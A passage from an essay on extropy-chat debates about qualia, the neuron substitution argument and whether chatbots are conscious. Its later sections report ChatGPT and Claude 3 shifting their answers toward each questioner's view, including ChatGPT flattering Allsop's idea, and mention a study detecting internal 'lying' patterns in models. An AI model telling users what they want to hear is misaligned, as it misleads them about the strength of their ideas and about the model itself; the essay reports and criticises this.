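Neither Clark nor Yudkowsky is known to have answered these invitations, though the archives may hold unnoticed replies. The two extropy-chat threads also do not mention the dangers of AI, which the list had discussed since the 1990s. Allsop came closer to the subject in his 2012 talk, where he said people who fear losing their jobs to smarter machines are missing the big picture. He saw the machines' purpose as finding out what each person wants and providing it. He thought providing it would be the easy part, so the important task was to record what everyone wants.

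### Who signs up

In the same talk Allsop said that "well more than half of the experts" seemed to agree with representational qualia theory, but he didn't say how many people supported it or any rival theory. The open letter that July and the follow-up both ranked the camps without giving figures. In the 2018 thread he again promised to show "concisely and quantitatively" what people believe, but didn't say how many had signed up to any camp.

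Totals alone would not establish the claim, because the participants had selected themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a field has 1,000 experts and 300 of them accept the theory. If one in ten of those 300 signs up but only one in fifty of the other 700 does, the theory's camp gets 30 supporters and the rival camps get 14 between them. The theory then has the support of 68 per cent of the experts on the site but only 30 per cent of those in the field. Giving experts more weight doesn't correct this, because the reader can only weight people who have signed up.

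There are good reasons to expect such a difference. Allsop founded the site, promoted the theory and spent years at conferences asking experts for their views. A philosopher who thinks the debate about qualia is confused has less reason to help word a camp about them. Allsop also told his 2012 audience that many participants were Mormon transhumanists, and that the theory was surprisingly close to what Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, had taught about spirit. Some of these Mormon participants may have found the theory attractive for that reason.

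Allsop knew about the limitation. He said in the talk that he wanted to reach well beyond Mormon transhumanists, and he conceded in the PhilPapers post that a survey is only as good as its participants. But he also argued there that experts could use the site to see which theories most of the field had abandoned, and stop spending time on them. That would be risky advice if the supporters of an "abandoned" theory had never joined.

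A listener at the talk worried instead that the search for consensus would turn into pressure to conform, and said he found contention very useful. Allsop agreed that people should want different things. He thought they should converge only on what is true and what works.

The site could provide better evidence by following the same people over time. If supporters of a camp said in advance which experimental result would change their minds, and then switched camps when it came, that would be informative even if the group were unrepresentative. Allsop also proposed judging an argument by how many people it converts, but that would measure its persuasiveness, and bad arguments sometimes persuade people. He told Wallace that data from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, had already falsified one camp on the site. He did not say which camp or how many of its supporters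 had switched.

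## Neuron substitution and chatbots on extropy-chat, 2017 to 2026

Canonizer has a topic on the neuron substitution argument, which Allsop believes makes functionalists think they have no alternative. In the argument, engineers replace someone's neurons one at a time with devices that work the same way, and the conclusion is that the person's experience could not change. In November 1997, long before Canonizer existed, Allsop predicted that the person would notice at once, because replacing the first part of the visual cortex would leave a blind spot. Broderick (1997), in *Replacing neurons with chips*, quoted this prediction next to James Rogers's objection that a synthetic duplicate could contain anything a neuron does.

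In December 2016 Stathis Papaioannou recommended a paper to extropy-chat in which Chalmers uses the neuron substitution argument. Allsop said they needed to take the argument seriously, and pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had published it in *Mind Children* in 1988. He and Papaioannou argued about it through the next two months, and were still arguing about it in 2025.

### The argument step by step

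Papaioannou based his main example on Allsop's guess that redness is a property of glutamate, a chemical neurons use to signal to one another. Allsop used glutamate for redness and glycine for greenness because the idea was easy to explain and disprove, but he never insisted on glutamate.

Papaioannou (2017), in *Do digital computers feel?*, compared glutamate to a key that fits a receptor on the next neuron and opens channels for charged atoms, which can make that neuron fire. If engineers made the first neuron release glycine instead, and gave the second neuron glycine receptors that opened the same channels, the second neuron would fire at exactly the same times as before. So would every neuron after it, down to the nerves that move the tongue, and the person would say that strawberries look as red as ever.

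Three days later, on 17 February, Papaioannou gave the general form:

1. The brain is a system of parts.
2. Each part interacts with its neighbours.
3. If a different part interacts with those neighbours in the same way, the whole brain will behave in the same way.
4. If the original part was essential for qualia, the qualia will change but the behaviour will not.
5. Think about what it would mean if step 4 were true.

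On 30 January Papaioannou asked how someone with such an implant could lose redness and not notice. Chalmers sharpens the puzzle by replacing only a small circuit, leaving the rest of the brain in place to notice a change. He imagines a switch between the original neurons and a silicon copy. If the copy produced blue where the neurons produced red, flicking the switch back and forth would make an apple change colour before the person's eyes, and the person would carry on as if nothing had happened.

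Allsop has held since 1999 that nobody can be wrong about their own qualia, so he can't accept this by saying, as others could, that people are sometimes badly wrong about their own experience. That makes the argument more awkward for him than for many others who think experience depends on the brain's material.

Papaioannou also stressed that the argument doesn't depend on any theory of physics. *Can philosophers produce scientific knowledge?* (Allsop, 2021) quotes a message in which Papaioannou supposed that the brain ran on magic from Zeus. He wrote that if different magic from Apollo could make the brain behave in the same way, it would reproduce the consciousness too.

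On 4 February 2017 Papaioannou asked Allsop to imagine an engineer who knows nothing about consciousness and copies only the mechanical and electrical effects of one body part. He asked whether there was any part for which this couldn't be done, even in theory. Allsop answered two days later that "only observable behaviour" assumes a way of observing that is blind to qualia. This missed the question, which was only whether the muscles would still move in the same way.

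### Allsop's "Theoretical Breakthrough?"

On 21 February Allsop told the list that they might have had a breakthrough, and that he was more confident of it than he had been the last hundred or so times he thought so. He copied in James Carroll, who he said had made the substitution argument to him hundreds of times over the years.

In *Theoretical Breakthrough?*, Allsop (2017) used a toy world with only three colours, in which glutamate has redness, glycine has greenness and aspartate has whiteness. A "binding neuron" takes in two of these chemicals at once and fires only when their qualities differ, which lets the system tell strawberries from leaves and report the difference. Several members thought glutamate had already been ruled out, so he renamed the first two chemicals "not glutamate" and "not glycine", as placeholders for whatever science might find. Ben Zaiboc, who held that knowing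 is a process, could read them as processes.

Suppose the system sees a strawberry beside a leaf. The binding neuron fires because one of its inputs carries glutamate and the other glycine. Papaioannou then replaces the glutamate and its receptor with glycine and a glycine receptor. Both inputs now carry glycine, which in this world means that both are greenness. But the new receptor passes on the same signal as the old one, so the binding neuron still fires, which signals a difference that no longer exists.

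Allsop called this a trick because, in his view, the swap had kept the output the same by destroying the system's ability to compare qualities, which was the function that mattered. He suggested that a real binding system might couple the two synapses chemically to sense whether both locks and keys were of the same type. Such a system would stop firing after the swap, and the person could report that something had changed.

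On this reply, engineers could never meet the condition in step 3, at least for the parts that carry and compare qualia, because no other material would affect the neighbouring parts in the same way. The reply is not an objection to the logic of the step. Allsop (2022) put this more plainly in *The relevance of glutamate in color experience*, where he said the argument depends on assuming that neurons do only what a computer's logic gates do and that the substitution will succeed. He predicted that the substitution would fail as soon as anyone replaced the first pixel of redness.

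A chemical coupling between synapses is itself an interaction between neighbouring parts, so a replacement that ignores it doesn't satisfy step 3. Papaioannou had already said that a component which performs a different function is not functionally identical. The engineers would have to copy the coupling as well, or replace both synapses and the binding neuron together. Allsop anticipated this reply, and complained that functionalists would swap out whatever he proposed, wherever in the brain he put it. But they can do that because the argument is general, and he didn't show that it fails at any particular place.

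Zaiboc had written the day before that he finally saw where they differed. Allsop thought that what went on inside the brain's "black boxes" mattered, while the others thought it didn't as long as the boxes interacted the same way. Zaiboc considered Allsop "profoundly incorrect" but at least understandable.

The only direct reply to the breakthrough found so far is from Clark (2017), who gave the name "Process X" to whatever Allsop thought the brain did beyond processing information. Clark argued that anything able to produce consciousness must be complex, so it must have parts, and the parts must exchange information to act coherently. If they are divided far enough, he argued, the remaining parts can only switch on or off, and Process X then looks very much like information processing. The alternative was a simple substance that somehow acts intelligently, which Clark thought it more honest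 to call a soul. His argument is a good reason to think that Process X would involve information, but it doesn't show that the material of the parts contributes nothing, which is the claim Allsop disputed.

Allsop had also said that a system modified in Papaioannou's way could no longer detect an inversion of its colours. Clark agreed and said this proved his point. He wrote that if reversing someone's qualia makes no difference to observers or to the person, it makes no difference at all.

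### Switched colours again

Twenty years earlier, Allsop had agreed with Clark that someone whose colours were switched at birth would behave like everyone else. The breakthrough is compatible with that. After a complete switch, the person experiences strawberries with greenness and leaves with redness, so the two still differ and the binding neuron still fires. Papaioannou's swap changes only one input, which makes the two the same.

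But if only the difference matters to behaviour, two voltages would work just as well, and the binding neuron is no reason to think that anyone needs redness to pick strawberries.

Other statements are harder to reconcile. On 15 February 2017 Allsop described two three-part systems joined by a larger system that monitors both. Engineers replace parts in one of the two until its colours are the reverse of the other's, yet each keeps indicating "It is red", and only the larger system can detect the difference. In 2022 he wrote that a system whose redness changed must itself report the change, or it wasn't working well enough to have conscious qualities.

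Resch (2022), replying about eleven hours later, argued that the 2022 prediction required new physics. Jason Resch is a computationalist, meaning he thinks the right computation is enough for a mind. He argued that a computer with the right program can predict anything that follows computable laws, and that all known physical laws are computable. He did not claim that neurons are like logic gates. If no device could reproduce what a neuron does, he reasoned, some undiscovered, uncomputable process must determine when neurons fire. He saw two options for Allsop: either qualia are simple and physics is strange, or physics is simple and even redness is a product of complex organisation. Resch preferred the second, and asked whether he had overlooked a third.

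Qualia could depend on the brain's material and still behave in computable ways, a possibility Porter had described on SL4 in 2001. A chip could then predict the effect of redness on the binding neuron without being able to produce that effect. But the neuron would have to respond to something other than currents and voltages, because engineers can produce those with many different materials. Allsop has not identified what else the neuron would respond to.

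### Linking two brains

Allsop thinks some description of a brain process in the neuroscience literature may already be a description of redness, but nobody knows which one. He wants researchers to match these descriptions to qualities like redness, then confirm each match by linking two brains so that one person directly experiences a quality in the other's. He didn't think they had to explain why redness exists, and compared it to gravity, which people can use for space flight without knowing why it exists.

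In August 2025 Allsop described the result he had in mind. If whatever gives Papaioannou redness were connected to Allsop's own brain, Allsop would say either that it was the same redness or that it was his greenness. He gave the brain's two hemispheres as a natural example of such a link, which he believes lets them share colours in a way that ordinary signals could not.

Allsop readily accepted that the glutamate theory would be false if people went on experiencing redness without glutamate. If a linked person found the same redness in a silicon device, the broader claim that redness needs a particular material would also be false. Neither result would refute representational qualia theory. Allsop told Papaioannou that any of its sub-camps on Canonizer might turn out to be right, and that they all share the prediction that something in the brain is redness and something binds it to other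 qualities.

His predictions about replaced neurons have not always been open to this sort of test:

| Date | Allsop's prediction | Would normal behaviour afterwards refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| November 1997 | The person notices a blind spot | Yes |
| February 2017 | The modified system may act normally, but its comparison of qualities is false | No |
| May 2022 | The substitution fails and the person reports a change | Yes |
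| July 2025 | If the substitution succeeds, the new system has no qualia | No |

Resch doubted that linking brains would work even if surgeons could do it. He noted that monkeys given a new colour receptor by gene editing needed several weeks before their brains could use it, so a colour-blind person might not be able to receive a sighted person's red. He also argued that if someone who loves chocolate merged with someone who hates it, at least one of them would not learn how chocolate had tasted to the other, whether the merged brain liked the taste, disliked it or had some third reaction. Allsop replied that chocolate was a needlessly complicated example. He said that with plain redness, the merged person could be aware of one person's redness bound to bad memories and the other's bound to good ones. Resch answered that this would be a new experience, and that the merged brain would be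 recalling the old ones with new machinery.

The substitution argument raises a further problem. If the link between two brains carries ordinary nerve signals, a chip that sends the same signals will pass the test, and Allsop will report redness whether or not the chip has any. If the link carries something else, he needs to say what it is before anyone can build it. He said in July 2025 that binding must do more than "cause and effect" communication. But the test ends with a person speaking, and their words are evidence of redness only if the redness causes them.

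### ChatGPT on both sides

On 23 July 2025 Allsop sent extropy-chat and two related lists *Chat GPT easily gets qualities and can probably describes them better* (Allsop, 2025), his conversation with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. He had told the chatbot that something in the brain must behave as it does because of its redness, and that the hard problem was really to find out what that something is. ChatGPT's answer began with "Yes" and called this "a profound and elegant way of reframing the hard problem". It then suggested that redness might be found in a pattern of neural firing, a way of integrating information, an electromagnetic field, or an intrinsic quality of some brain state.

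This support was weaker than it looked, because a functionalist could accept the first two items. Resch made much the same point two days later. He saw value in the approach, but said that where to look depends on the theory of mind one already holds, and that even matching scans from a thousand brains wouldn't show that those people experience red alike.

Most of the discussion continued on *The Important Questions*, a smaller list. Papaioannou asked there, for the sake of argument, why ChatGPT might not have its own feelings attached to words, unlike any human feeling. Allsop replied that the only relevant properties of a language model were voltages standing for on and off, and that he couldn't imagine a voltage having a felt quality. He added that nobody had selected qualities for the model to use. Papaioannou pointed out that neurons also either fire or don't, and that computer hardware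 is made of complicated physical matter too. He asked how Allsop knew that some other quality wasn't simply a component of a chip, if redness can simply be glutamate.

That question is harder for Allsop than it would be for someone who tied experience to living cells. He answered that language models lack subjective binding. Papaioannou later said he didn't see what the fuss about binding was, since a self-driving car combines input from its cameras, lidar and sonar without a special circuit.

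On 28 July Papaioannou posted his own ChatGPT answer, this one critical of Allsop, and said he agreed with it. According to the answer, Allsop's theory can never be proved wrong if he concludes that redness has silently vanished even when a person with replaced neurons still reports seeing red. The objection is a good one regardless of who wrote it.

Within five days, the same chatbot had produced both enthusiastic support for Allsop and a competent attack on him. Language models learn from human writing, including arguments about qualia, and Allsop's posts have been public for decades. A model can therefore produce either side's case when a user's message leads that way. ChatGPT's agreement shows that Allsop's idea can be stated clearly and resembles positions philosophers have already named, but it isn't independent evidence that the idea is true. By Allsop's theory, ChatGPT has never experienced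 redness and was discussing it entirely from description. For much the same reason, Yudkowsky's "Chalmers Test" of 1999 excluded machines that had been fed other people's writing on consciousness.

By 16 August the discussion had become so friendly that Allsop asked whether they had finally reached "a scientific consensus". Resch replied within minutes that the two main kinds of physicalism they were debating were incompatible. Two hours later Papaioannou wondered how anyone could tell whether plasma beings inside stars experience redness when neutrinos pass through them.

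### Clark and Resch on conscious machines

More than a year earlier, Clark (2024) had posted *My conversation with Claude-3*, an exchange about the chatbot's own consciousness. Anthropic had released the model a few days before. Claude 3 at first denied having inner experience. Clark observed that people have direct access only to their own consciousness, and asked whether its situation was so different. The model then conceded that it could not rule out some form of consciousness, and thanked him for the point. As in Allsop's conversation, the answers moved towards the questioner's view, so they are weak evidence of what the model is like inside.

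Brent Meeker, a member of another list and easily confused with Allsop in these threads, objected that everything in the chatbot came from text that humans had consciously typed. Clark replied that models also learn from text written by other models. He added that people don't learn basic emotions such as fear either, because their genes wire them in.

The study that interested Clark in November 2025 tried to overcome this problem. By Clark's account, the researchers found internal patterns that appear when a model is lying. These patterns appeared when models denied being conscious, but not when a prompt made them observe their own processing and they reported some awareness. He called this legitimate evidence, though not proof. The study was probably one by Cameron Berg and colleagues. According to the overview *the state of ai consciousness research*, that study covered GPT, Claude and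 Gemini models and used prompts that never mentioned consciousness or feeling.

A result like that is more informative than a friendly conversation, since it doesn't depend on taking the model's words at face value. But the absence of a lying pattern shows at most that the model doesn't represent what it is saying as false. A model trained on human descriptions of thinking could represent "I am aware" as true and be mistaken. Meeker tried a similar prompt on the Perplexity chatbot, got a long commentary on writing a poem about a cat, and saw no sign of self-consciousness in it. He thought that a chatbot repeating what conscious people had written showed only that it had read their writing.

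Clark's main argument, which did not depend on the study, was that natural selection acts on behaviour, so it could have produced consciousness only if consciousness is an unavoidable by-product of intelligence. That explains why intelligent animals might be conscious, but it leaves open whether consciousness is a by-product of intelligence itself or of the way neurons produce intelligence. Allsop could accept the second.

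In August 2025 Resch proposed that the simplest conscious state belongs to any process that reliably enters one state or another depending on some fact, as a thermostat does. He saw no reason in principle why a language model couldn't have experiences without eyes, since people see red strawberries in dreams. Gordon Swobe, who thought that a chatbot without a body could have no feelings, asked about a cradle that rocks when the wind blows. Resch admitted that calling the cradle conscious sounded ridiculous, but he defended the idea and asked why neurons responding to calcium ions were any less strange. His view implies that ChatGPT is almost certainly conscious of something, as is a thermostat, but leaves open whether either experiences anything like redness.

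Resch also offered an explanation of why nobody can put redness into words. Let *A* and *B* be the functions that Alice's and Bob's brains compute, so that Bob's experience of red is *B*(red). Giving Alice a complete description *d* of Bob's brain produces only *A*(*d*), and Resch claimed that no input *x* would make *A*(*x*) equal *B*(red). This doesn't follow mathematically, because two different functions can give the same output. For example, doubling 2 and adding 1 to 3 both give 4. Resch's claim holds only if the experience is the whole process and not just its result. In that case, Alice and Bob could never share any experience exactly, and Allsop's brain-linking test could not succeed even for plain red.

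Allsop was still posting to *The Important Questions* in October 2025, but no post of his from 2026 has turned up. Clark has kept posting. Clark (2026) sent *A Social Network For AI Agents, although humans are free to observe* to extropy-chat on 31 January. It described Moltbook, a site where AI agents talk to one another, and mentioned an agent that had called its own forgetfulness "embarrassing" and asked the others for advice.

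In June, Clark (2026) wrote in *Pope Leo and A* that many people had stopped treating the Turing test as a sign of moral worth once computers could pass it, but that he had not. He again called it a brute fact that consciousness is how data feels when something processes it intelligently. Meeker replied that calling intelligent computers conscious was like calling steel strong, which is true in one sense of the word and false in others. Clark thought it mattered more whether computers believe that people deserve moral consideration than whether people believe that computers do.
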